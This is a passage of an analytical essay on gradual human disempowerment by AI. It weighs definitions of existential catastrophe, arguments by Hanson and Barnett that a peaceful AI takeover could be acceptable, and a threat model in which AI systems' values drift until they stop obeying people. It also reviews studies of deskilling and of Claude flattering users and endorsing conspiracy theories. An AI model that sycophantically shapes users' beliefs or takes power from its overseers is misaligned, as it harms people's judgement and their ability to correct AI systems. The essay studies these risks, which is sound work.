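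The drifting version fits the description of decay. The recoverable version is not a flawed realisation, because people can still remedy it. The served version is a flawed realisation only if comfort without control is worth a small fraction of what people could otherwise have had. In Bostrom's example of technology put to poor use, machines that feel nothing have replaced people, whereas in the served version people still exist and feel fine.

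*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses the term unrecoverable dystopia for a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". According to a glossary on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Ord sorts such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. The served version would have to be a desired dystopia. That category allows for a terrible world full of satisfied people, but it doesn't show that the served version is one, because the dispute is about whether such a life has much value. The drifting version would change category, because people would want it at first and stop wanting it when the hospitals declined.

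The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves compared these definitions with others that measure the loss directly. As Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets it out, the yardstick is the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of that value, which she says could be 90% or 50%. With V for the value of the future and α for the fraction, the condition is

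V(before) − V(after) > α × (V(before) − V(extinction))

V can be the value of the future that actually happens, which gives a definition based on lost value. It can also be the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, which gives a definition based on lost expected value.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and α is 50%. A handover to AI is a catastrophe if the future after it is worth less than 50. Say everyone values the drifting version at 5. Someone who cares only about health and happiness might value the served version at 110, while someone who thinks self-government is most of what matters might value it at 30. Someone with a mixed view might value it at 80 and think people have lost a fifth of the value of their future, which is a large cost but not an existential catastrophe.

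The served version is therefore a catastrophe, judged by lost value, only for the person who rates it at 30. If we judge by lost expected value instead, the verdict depends on what people know on the day of the handover. If they can't tell the served version from the drifting one, both get the same verdict. The handover is then a catastrophe for the person with the mixed view if the chance of drift exceeds 40%, and for the person who cares only about welfare if it exceeds 57%. It is a catastrophe for the person who values self-government most even if there is no chance of drift.

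| Definition | Recoverable version | Served version | Drifting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's flawed realisation | No | Only if comfort without control has a small fraction of the value within reach | Yes |
| Ord's unrecoverable dystopia | No | Only if it has little or no value | Yes |
| Greaves: lost value | Only if people never go back and self-government is most of what matters | Only if self-government is most of what matters | Yes |
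| Greaves: lost expected value | Depends on the chance that people go back | Depends on the chance of drift, as people saw it | Same as the served version, if people couldn't tell them apart |

The recoverable version falls outside Bostrom's and Ord's definitions because the loss isn't permanent. Greaves points out that definitions based on lost value don't require permanence unless someone adds that condition. She imagines a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling and argues that such a small chance shouldn't stop people from calling it a catastrophe. A right to take back control adds little to the expected value of the future if nobody will ever use it. On the figures above, a person who values life without self-government at 30 should call the recoverable version a catastrophe if the chance that people ever take back control is below about 29%.

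Greaves also describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. It seems to her that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when the public finds out. In the drifting version, the catastrophe would likewise come when people lose the means of going back, perhaps decades before the first hospital gets worse. Greaves also considers using objective chances instead of people's evidence. The served and drifting versions could then differ from the start, because a flaw in the systems could already make drift likely, whether or not anyone knew.

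Gradual change is a problem for any definition of catastrophe that requires a single event. Suppose a society hands over control in many small steps, which together reduce the expected value of its future by 5% a year. No single year's steps destroy close to half of that value, but after 14 years more than half is gone. To count this as a catastrophe, a definition has to compare two distant dates, which Greaves's version with objective chances can do.

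### Power over people and power to do things

The philosopher Adam Bales shows in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that AI systems could gain power without people losing it, because power over someone differs from power to do something. Power over someone is the ability to get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't. Power to do something is a capacity to act, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients it cures. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns their capacity to achieve goals, so it doesn't establish that people will be less able to achieve theirs.

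Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but his three kinds of human disempowerment also apply to a gradual handover. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good everyday life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful pursuits. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People in the test case are almost completely disenfranchised but not incapacitated, since they can cure more diseases and visit more places than people can today. Whether the systems dominate them depends on the theory of domination. Bales mentions a view on which power over a person is domination unless the holder exercises it for her benefit, and on that view the served version would involve no domination. Pettit, who thought even a kind master dominates his slave, would reject this test. In the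 drifting version, people are disenfranchised first and incapacitated later, and by the time they notice the incapacitation, they no longer have the influence to stop it.

Bales describes another future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and govern themselves there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and run a civilisation across it. Humanity has no say in nearly everything that happens. He leaves open whether this is bad and whether it even counts as disempowerment. People on that Earth might have a far smaller share of all influence than people in the test case. So anyone who finds the test case worse must care about something other than the size of the share, probably whether people can run the society they live in.

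### A loss compared with what?

An opponent can reply that it is doubtful people ever had control to lose, if control means that humanity as a whole chooses where it is going. Hardly any individual has changed the course of history, and most of those who did were rulers. No electorate voted for the industrial revolution. Railways, cities and the telephone spread because millions of people made small decisions for their own reasons, and voters who disliked the result had to live with it.

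The succession of generations makes it harder to say when a loss of control is a catastrophe. A Roman senator would have been appalled by modern Italy, but he had no right to prevent it. Every generation hands the world to successors whose values it would partly reject, and people call this progress or decline, not a catastrophe. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that people should regard AI systems as such successors. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people shape how their descendants behave, and he thinks these have been mostly cultural for at least ten thousand years. On his account, AI systems are descendants because people are giving them human tendencies such as humour, friendship, law and the love of liberty, which they will pass on to the systems they build. He adds that natural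 selection doesn't favour a generation that fights its own descendants for being strange.

Hanson compares fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth because people born in space might come to outnumber those on Earth. He says there is no rivalry to take sides in before any such people exist.

His appeal to natural selection is a weak ethical argument, since selection has favoured many things that people rightly resist. The analogy with children also leaves something out. In the test case people still have human children, who grow up alongside the AI systems and have much less say than the systems do. A parent might welcome all her descendants and still object to one branch of the family permanently making all the decisions for the other. Earlier generations also lost control to people who could change what they inherited, as today's Italians can undo what their grandparents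 did. The grandchildren of the people in the served version don't have that ability.

That difference suggests the argument has to show that people would lose a power they already have and that one generation normally passes on to the next, rather than a mastery over history that they never had. The most plausible candidate is the power to correct serious mistakes, which groups of people have now and then used. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People made such corrections slowly and often failed, but they could make them because institutions needed their work, taxes and consent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode that influence.

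The loss should also be measured against what would happen otherwise, which may be worse than the present. Suppose people today correct 30% of their serious collective mistakes within a generation. That figure would fall to 25% without a handover, because governments get better at surveillance, and to 2% with one. The handover is then responsible for a loss of 23 points. An advocate who compares the test case with full human control would count a loss of 98 points, most of which people never had or were going to lose anyway.

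Comparing the test case with the best possible future has a similar effect. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000, human government will probably achieve 100 and the served version 80. Human government then forgoes 90% of humanity's potential and the served version 92%, so most of what sounds like a catastrophe in the served version would probably happen under human government too. Greaves rejects this measure of potential for another reason. The value of the best future still possible almost never falls, because even a nearly hopeless dictatorship leaves the best future possible. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. Kulveit and colleagues' "loss of human potential" would then have to mean that the future is worth less on average than it would otherwise have been.

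### Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment

Landowning aristocrats lost control of society, in many cases without becoming worse off. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how they entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but became a minor or irrelevant force within one or two centuries. New wealth came from factories and railways, which newcomers often built, and managers knew far more about these businesses than the people who financed them. Each round of growth left the old owners with a smaller share. If they kept 99% of their share each time, they would still have about half of the original after 69 rounds, but if they kept 50%, which is probably too generous according to the essay, they would have under 1% of it after seven.

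The essay predicts that people who own the AI economy will be diluted in the same way, though they may live in great abundance. It gives this as a reason to prevent AI systems from becoming independent economic agents with long-term aims. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, accepts the forecast but thinks the outcome may be good.

He points out that many individual aristocrats gained from industry even as their class declined. Some became industrialists, and the descendants of aristocrats have medicine and comforts that no eighteenth-century duke could buy. Most other people also gained from the change, so an impartial observer would not have wanted the aristocrats to stop it to protect their own position.

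Barnett applies both points to AI. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, he complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures, one in which people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well and are treated well, and another in which they are poor and oppressed. He thinks the first is acceptable and more or less what will happen by default, while the second would be much worse but is less likely. Dung agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly and said he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

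Barnett is optimistic because people could become richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of it fell to 1%, they would still have ten times as much as they have today. They could live on rents, dividends, state benefits and the few jobs for which customers prefer a person, much as retired people live now.

He also argues that AI systems may themselves matter morally. He imagines robots that behave exactly like people and feel joy and pain as people do, but are made of silicon. If they lawfully came to own most of the world, he would see no more reason to object than if some group of human beings did. He therefore distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems seize power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people hand over power through trade and law. He thinks the violent kind is wrong and the peaceful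 kind is probably good, or at least neutral.

Greaves reaches the compatible conclusion that replacing humanity with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are also intelligent and sentient. On the earlier figures, a trillion happy AI systems could raise the value of the future far above 100, and losing human agency would then not count as an existential catastrophe. But if the systems feel nothing, their success has no value in itself on a view that counts only feelings. Barnett relies on a view that counts satisfied preferences, which makes it easier for AI systems to matter morally, though people who think feelings are what matter won't share it. Unlike the aristocracy, which lost power to people who certainly had interests, humans in the test case may have lost something that nobody gained.

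Someone who grants that AI systems could have rights may still object to creating them. Bales notes that if a society already included AI systems that had moral status and outnumbered people, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence. But he says it doesn't follow that people deciding whether to create such a society should want one. Another of Barnett's critics imagines a nursery of babies who, according to an oracle, will be enormously influential. One can respect the adults they will become and still take unusual care over how they grow up.

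### Who would enforce the law?

Barnett's peaceful future depends on people keeping their property and other legal rights after they can no longer defend them. He argues that everyone is already in this situation. One person is helpless against the rest of humanity, but she keeps her house because society as a whole maintains laws that protect her.

Critics answer that the people who maintain those laws need them too. A police officer who evicts a squatter from a pensioner's house expects to be a pensioner one day, and a government that stole pensions would lose votes and taxes. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, a person whose title deed they ignored would have nobody to turn to for help. One critic asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats. Another argues that rulers began to treat ordinary people well when firearms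 made mass armies worth having, and that they will stop when AI weapons make such armies useless. Kulveit doubts that force is special, since a ruler with money can hire soldiers, but he agrees that people are safer when the powerful need them for something.

The aristocracy's record is less reassuring than Barnett suggests. In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader remarks that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another asks about the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty. Revolutionaries shot or expelled many of those who lost power, and the heirs people notice today are largely from families that survived. The survivors also lived under laws that their fellow citizens had written for human beings in general. An impoverished baron needed food, clean air and safe streets, as did the voters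 who had replaced him, but AI systems would not share most of those needs.

AI systems could also harm people legally, by outbidding them. Economic growth increases the supply of manufactured goods much more easily than that of farmland, fresh water or energy, and the essay warns that AI systems might price people out of energy. If someone's income rises tenfold but the price of bread rises fiftyfold, they can buy only a fifth as much bread. Barnett agrees that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but expects so much abundance that providing for everyone would be easy.

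He also expects good treatment for a reason that doesn't depend on goodwill. War destroys resources and may fail, so parties with opposed aims usually do better by bargaining. He says in the discussion beneath Leong's post that economists' models predict this even when one side is much stronger and cares nothing for the other. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that economists have not settled what causes wars. For example, if the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99% and people put theirs at 50%, each may demand more than the other will concede. Bales argues that systems that far surpassed people might have little reason to control them, because human labour would be worthless and human resistance harmless, but that the benefits of trade would no longer give those systems a reason not to harm people.

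Barnett himself described how a peaceful handover could go wrong in a 2023 forecast. People would retire as their labour lost its value, and would cede real power to AI systems while keeping their titles. The systems would be happy to work for them at first, but their values would drift, and at some point they would decide to stop obeying them. This is the drifting version of the test case, and he called it somewhat likely and very bad. He has since said that he should have distinguished peaceful from violent disempowerment, but that the scenario remains his best guess at how things could go wrong. He and his critics therefore agree that a handover could end badly, but disagree about how likely that is and whether keeping control would be a good way to guard against it.

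### Control as insurance

In the instrumental case, human control is valuable as insurance, not for its own sake. People keep the power to dismiss their AI systems in case the systems one day fail them, and accept slower decisions and worse laws in return. In most years, they get no benefit from this. In Bales's version of the argument, people who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the decisions that shape civilisation, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

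The value of the insurance is the instrumental loss given earlier, d × r × H − e, where d is the chance of failure, r is the share of the harm that people would avert, H is the harm, and e is the harm from people's own mistakes. If the handover is permanent, d is much larger than the yearly risk, because that risk recurs every year. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century and passes 50% after about 700 years. An opponent can reply that systems deserve more trust after behaving well for a century. If the yearly risk halved every hundred years, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 18%.

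With H at 100, a d of 10% and an r of one half, the insurance is worth 5 before subtracting e. People's own record therefore matters, and it is not good. Greaves cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If the lower figure was right, human leaders took as much risk in two weeks of 1962 as a system with a 0.1% yearly chance of failure would pose over about 400 years. The two disasters aren't equal, since the survivors of a nuclear war might still have rebuilt a society of their own, while a permanent handover leaves people nothing to rebuild with. But an advocate who calls human control a safeguard also has to count the dangers that come from humans.

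She also has to show that other safeguards would not prevent the same harm. Bales suggests that AI systems that care about human flourishing might build protections against those that don't. If such protections would stop 80% of the harm, r includes only the part of the remaining 20% that people could prevent.

Despite these difficulties, the instrumental case requires much less agreement about values than the intrinsic case. Theories of wellbeing differ on whether contented people who decide nothing are worse off, but all of them imply that sick and hungry people are. Hanson might wonder whether people ever steered history, and Barnett might care about AI systems as much as about humans, but both could still accept that a society should be able to dismiss a guardian that has begun to starve it.

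Both cases require the handover to happen and to last, but the instrumental case also requires that the systems later fail people in a way that people could have prevented. Suppose a lasting handover has a probability of 30%. If the chance of later failure is 40% and people would have averted half the harm, the expected share of the harm that control would prevent is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Someone who relies on the intrinsic case doesn't need the last two figures, but she must multiply the 30% by her credence that losing agency is a disaster in itself. If that credence is 20%, the result is also 6%. New evidence is likely to reduce doubt about whether the systems will fail people, but unlikely to reduce doubt about whether losing agency is a disaster in itself.

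The two cases also imply different objections. If agency matters in itself, people in the recoverable version may already have lost a good deal, because they have stopped using it. An advocate of the instrumental case could accept AI systems writing every law in the country, provided that people could tell when the laws had begun to harm them and could still write their own.

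## What do studies show about people losing agency without minding?

Human control works as insurance only if people notice when AI fails them and can still do the work themselves. Researchers have begun to study both abilities, though in individuals rather than societies. Some have looked at how people use a chatbot in their private lives. Others have taken AI away from doctors, programmers and volunteers to see how well they manage without it.

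### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, in one week of December 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might leave people "situationally disempowered", meaning that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

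Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest, which is home to endangered species, is only degraded scrub. It might pressure her, without her realising, into putting economic needs above nature. Or she might be short of time and have it write her public comment, which then fails to express her view.

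A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these distortions. A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential of the rest from none to severe. A conversation gets a mild rating for actions if the user asks whether to send a message now, and a severe one if she hands over many decisions in several parts of her life. A severe rating for beliefs means the chatbot confirmed a delusion or invented information. For value judgements, it means the user systematically left moral questions to the chatbot.

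Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting that they sent something Claude wrote. The table gives approximate frequencies from their study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
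| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are per conversation, so they don't show what share of people have a problem. If each user had 500 conversations a year, and every conversation carried the same 1 in 1,300 chance of a severe rating for beliefs, about 32% of users would have at least one conversation rated severe in a year. If all the severe conversations belonged to 1% of users, the other 99% would have none. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so their data can't show which case is closer to the truth. Rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software.

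The ratings are rough. In over 95% of checks, the model's rating was within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Mild ratings were two to four times as common as moderate ones, so a model that often confused neighbouring levels could pass this check and still badly misestimate how common each level is. The filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

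In Anthropic's examples, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later said the words hadn't really been theirs. Others adopted conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and most of them expressed no regret. Anthropic points out that nobody had manipulated these people into giving up their judgement. They asked Claude what to do or write, and usually accepted the answer.

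### A company studying its own product

When the study appeared in January 2026, two of its four authors worked for Anthropic. The company's models did the rating, and it has an obvious interest in low figures because it earns money when people use Claude. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI threatens human influence, so they may have been inclined to see it happening. These possible biases run in opposite directions, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

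A more serious problem is that the conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can rate them again. *Who's in Charge?* was a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but peer reviewers usually judge a paper without access to such data. A Claude model may also rate too favourably the answers that it would have given itself. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so a rival company could repeat the study on its own chatbot. Until one does, the finding that such conversations occur is more reliable than any of the rates, which may not apply to other chatbots.

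### What a thumbs-up proves

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those with likewise moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements or actions.

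A defender of handing decisions to AI can read these figures as consent, since the users asked for help, liked what they got, and could have ended the conversation at any time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a "robust human desire to defer". A critic can read the same figures as evidence of a harm that people don't notice. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with them too readily, and people tend to like agreement.

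Approval supports the first reading only if people would approve less often when something had gone wrong. If a user has an 80% chance of approving when delegation has served her well and a 20% chance when it has harmed her, her approval is four times as likely in the first case and is decent evidence that she was well served. If the chance is 80% in both cases, her approval is not evidence either way.

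The study gives some idea of b. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-ups than average, so for beliefs, b is high and approval is nearly worthless as evidence. This is another form of the adaptive preferences problem, because what may have harmed these users also shaped their opinion of it.

Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, partly because of how the researchers defined this group. The model often identified these cases by the user's regret, so a user who sent a message that betrayed her values and never regretted it would probably not be among them. Anthropic's summary presents the low ratings as people turning against such conversations once they have acted on them, but the ratings are weak evidence of how many people would notice that they had acted against their values.

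Approval also affects how chatbots behave, because companies train them partly on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts that invited a bad answer. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will like, choose among them. This hardly changed the share of answers in which the chatbot took over the user's judgement. So training on approval may not push chatbots strongly towards such answers, but it doesn't prevent them either.

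Moderate and severe ratings became more common over the year, even within the riskiest subjects. Claude may have changed, or its users may have become more willing to confide in it. People with ordinary complaints may also have stopped sending feedback as the models improved, leaving a larger share of troubled conversations in the sample.

### Doctors after the AI has gone

Researchers can measure people's skill, and not just the opinions they give with a thumbs-up, by taking the AI away. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that may become cancer, such as adenomas. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced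 it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A loss of skill would explain the fall, but so might a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing rather than an established effect.

A later and larger trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from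 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last.

The trial's null result does not rule out a real effect. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23% to about 31%. That range just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, but it includes a fall of five percentage points, which would matter to patients. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Trainees usually improve with practice, so an unchanged result could hide some loss, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on its own.

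By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study relied on past records and included only six doctors. Together, the three studies suggest that routine use of AI may weaken this skill, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

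### Skills that people never acquire

A person who learns a job with AI may never gain the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average.

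The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. That matters for the instrumental case because people who supervise AI need that skill more than they need to write everything themselves. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, the four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

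Both groups enjoyed the work, but participants with AI reported learning less, so they at least partly noticed what had happened. They may have knowingly accepted this as a reasonable trade, since the researchers had told them to work fast and paid everyone the same. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show whether a programmer who used AI on the first day would be behind after six months in the job.

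In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also stop trying. In their first experiment, American volunteers solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the volunteers used an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The volunteers who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

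Liu and colleagues recognised a flaw in their first experiment. They had excluded people who could not solve easy fractions, but such people in the AI group could stay in by getting the answers from the assistant. To prevent this in a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they tested everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was small enough to be due to chance.

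People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers did worst, solving 65%. Those in the AI group who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% solved by people who never had the option. Neither of the last two groups had help from AI, so the gap between them must be due to chance or differences between the people. The same may be true of part of the shortfall among those who used the AI for answers. Volunteers who expect the same pay whatever they do also have little reason to struggle with fractions after losing a machine that did them instantly, so the lower scores may reflect a brief dip in effort rather than a loss of ability.

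### Trusting AI too much and too little

Even a skilled person may not use her skill if she trusts the AI. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and another in which wrong advice misled doctors with training in AI. Shen and Tamkin found people relying on AI by accident. In early trials on another recruitment site, about a third of the people they had told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

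But people can also rely on AI too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 might have served patients better by deferring to it more often. If people start to overrule AI less often, they could therefore be growing more dependent on it or getting better at judging when to trust it.

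In the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, more than 100 experts conclude that early evidence suggests reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. They describe the course of AI as a whole as "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Liu's experiments and the Norwegian trial came later, and have added to the evidence but also made it more mixed. The experts' conclusion is about what AI may do to individual users, and is not a finding that humanity is losing control.

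### When delegation becomes a loss of agency

These studies concern different things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another:

| What is at issue | Example | Question that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A programmer can't find an error without AI | How well does she do the task unaided? |
| Reliance | A clerk signs whatever the AI drafts | How often does he follow the AI when it is wrong? |
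| Endorsed delegation | A shopkeeper lets software file her taxes and is glad to | Would she choose this again if she knew what it did and could stop? |
| Loss of agency | A tenant objects to the system that sets rents, and nobody can change it | If people's aims changed, would anything turn out differently? |

The shopkeeper relies completely on the software and may have forgotten how to fill in a tax form. She has still lost no agency worth worrying about, because she has decided what she wants and can hire an accountant tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about navigation. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them, so someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has a satellite receiver is not disempowered.

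People can also lose influence while keeping their skills. An official might still have every skill needed to draft a law but work for a ministry that no longer reads what people draft. Tests like those in the colonoscopy trials and the programming experiment would miss this loss because they measure skill.

The Claude study comes closest to measuring agency, but it doesn't define agency as the capacity to form aims and affect what happens by acting on them. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, most people in the test case might be doing well. Of the two voters described earlier, Tom would count as disempowered because he wrongly believes that voters decide, but Ruth would not, as long as her indifference to who writes the laws is really her own. A country of people like Ruth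 could score perfectly on this measure while AI systems made nearly all of its decisions.

### From individuals to a civilisation

Sharma and colleagues accept that humanity could lose influence with or without much distortion of individual beliefs and values, but they suggest one way the two might be connected. If people working with AI produce more than people working alone, but their work reflects their values less faithfully, competition could fill the economy with work that fewer people would endorse. They did not test this, and whether such pressures operate across a whole society needs separate evidence. A claim about a permanent loss of control also concerns people who can't stop using AI, but everyone in the studies above could.

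Better experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. For example, a city's housing office could give a random half of its caseworkers an AI system that drafts their decisions. Before the trial, all the caseworkers would write down which applicants they think should come first and why. Every three months, they would all work for a week without AI on files in which researchers had planted mistakes. These repeated tests would show whether a dip like the one Liu and colleagues found disappears overnight or grows from year to year.

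The researchers should also record how long people take to get back to their old standard. A caseworker who needs two days is just out of practice. If she still can't do the job after two months, and none of her colleagues can either, the office can no longer go back in practice, even if the rules allow it.

To test for regret, the researchers could show caseworkers the decisions in which the AI departed from their written priorities and ask whether they stand by the result. They should ask again some weeks later, and put the same questions to caseworkers who never had AI, since people also regret some of their own decisions. This would be much better evidence of consent than a thumbs-up, because the caseworkers would know what had changed. It would not be conclusive, because someone who now prefers the AI's priorities may have learned something or may have absorbed them from a year of reading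 its drafts.

Finally, some caseworkers should ask to have their old way of working back, to see whether the office agrees. If they recover their skills, approve of what the AI did and choose to switch it on again, they have delegated. If they want to return to their own priorities and the office can't or won't let them, they have lost agency, however satisfied they were before.

Results from one housing office would be little evidence about a civilisation, but results from many could provide an estimate of r, the share of later harm that people would avert if they kept control. Proponents of the instrumental case now have to guess r. If caseworkers caught 60% of the planted mistakes at the start and 30% after two years with AI, keeping people formally in charge might be worth only half as much as it first seemed, unless the office also had them keep practising the work.

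## How could a comfortable loss of control become permanent?

A housing office whose caseworkers have forgotten how to do their jobs can hire people from another office, unless every other office has the same problem or nobody who could do the hiring sees a reason to. For a loss of control to be permanent, something has to keep people from correcting it, generation after generation. Kulveit and colleagues look for that obstacle in the reasons institutions treat people well.

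### Why institutions look after people

Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a shopper in a rich country with coffee because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody finds her work useful. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Such an economy serves people without anyone planning it, because people are most of the workforce and most of the customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, the shopper loses her wages, and firms have less reason to sell what she wants.

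The change could start before AI can do the work. If a job looks likely to vanish within ten years, students won't train for it and employers won't pay to teach it. Skilled people then become scarce, which strengthens the case for using AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing recruits has to offer them something. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could instead raise the revenue, watch the crowd and operate the weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy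 would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton". A few people would still be in control, but everyone else could no longer count on officials to refuse bad orders.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and act on an ideology without healthy human believers.

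History only partly supports the idea that being needed protects people. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Wages rose in England and serfdom declined, but in much of eastern Europe, over the following centuries, lords tied their peasants more tightly to the land. Workers gain from being needed only if they can refuse to work. Conversely, pensioners in modern democracies do little paid work and no military service, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes matter only while officials and soldiers treat election results as binding, and that officials and soldiers are still people. Even so, usefulness seems to be one of several things that protect people, and losing it might leave the others in place for a long time.

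### How a remedy can move the problem

Kulveit and colleagues think that if AI weakened people's position in the economy, it could also weaken their influence over the state, which they might have hoped would protect them. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. A less responsive state could in turn use its power over the economy and the media to weaken people's influence on both.

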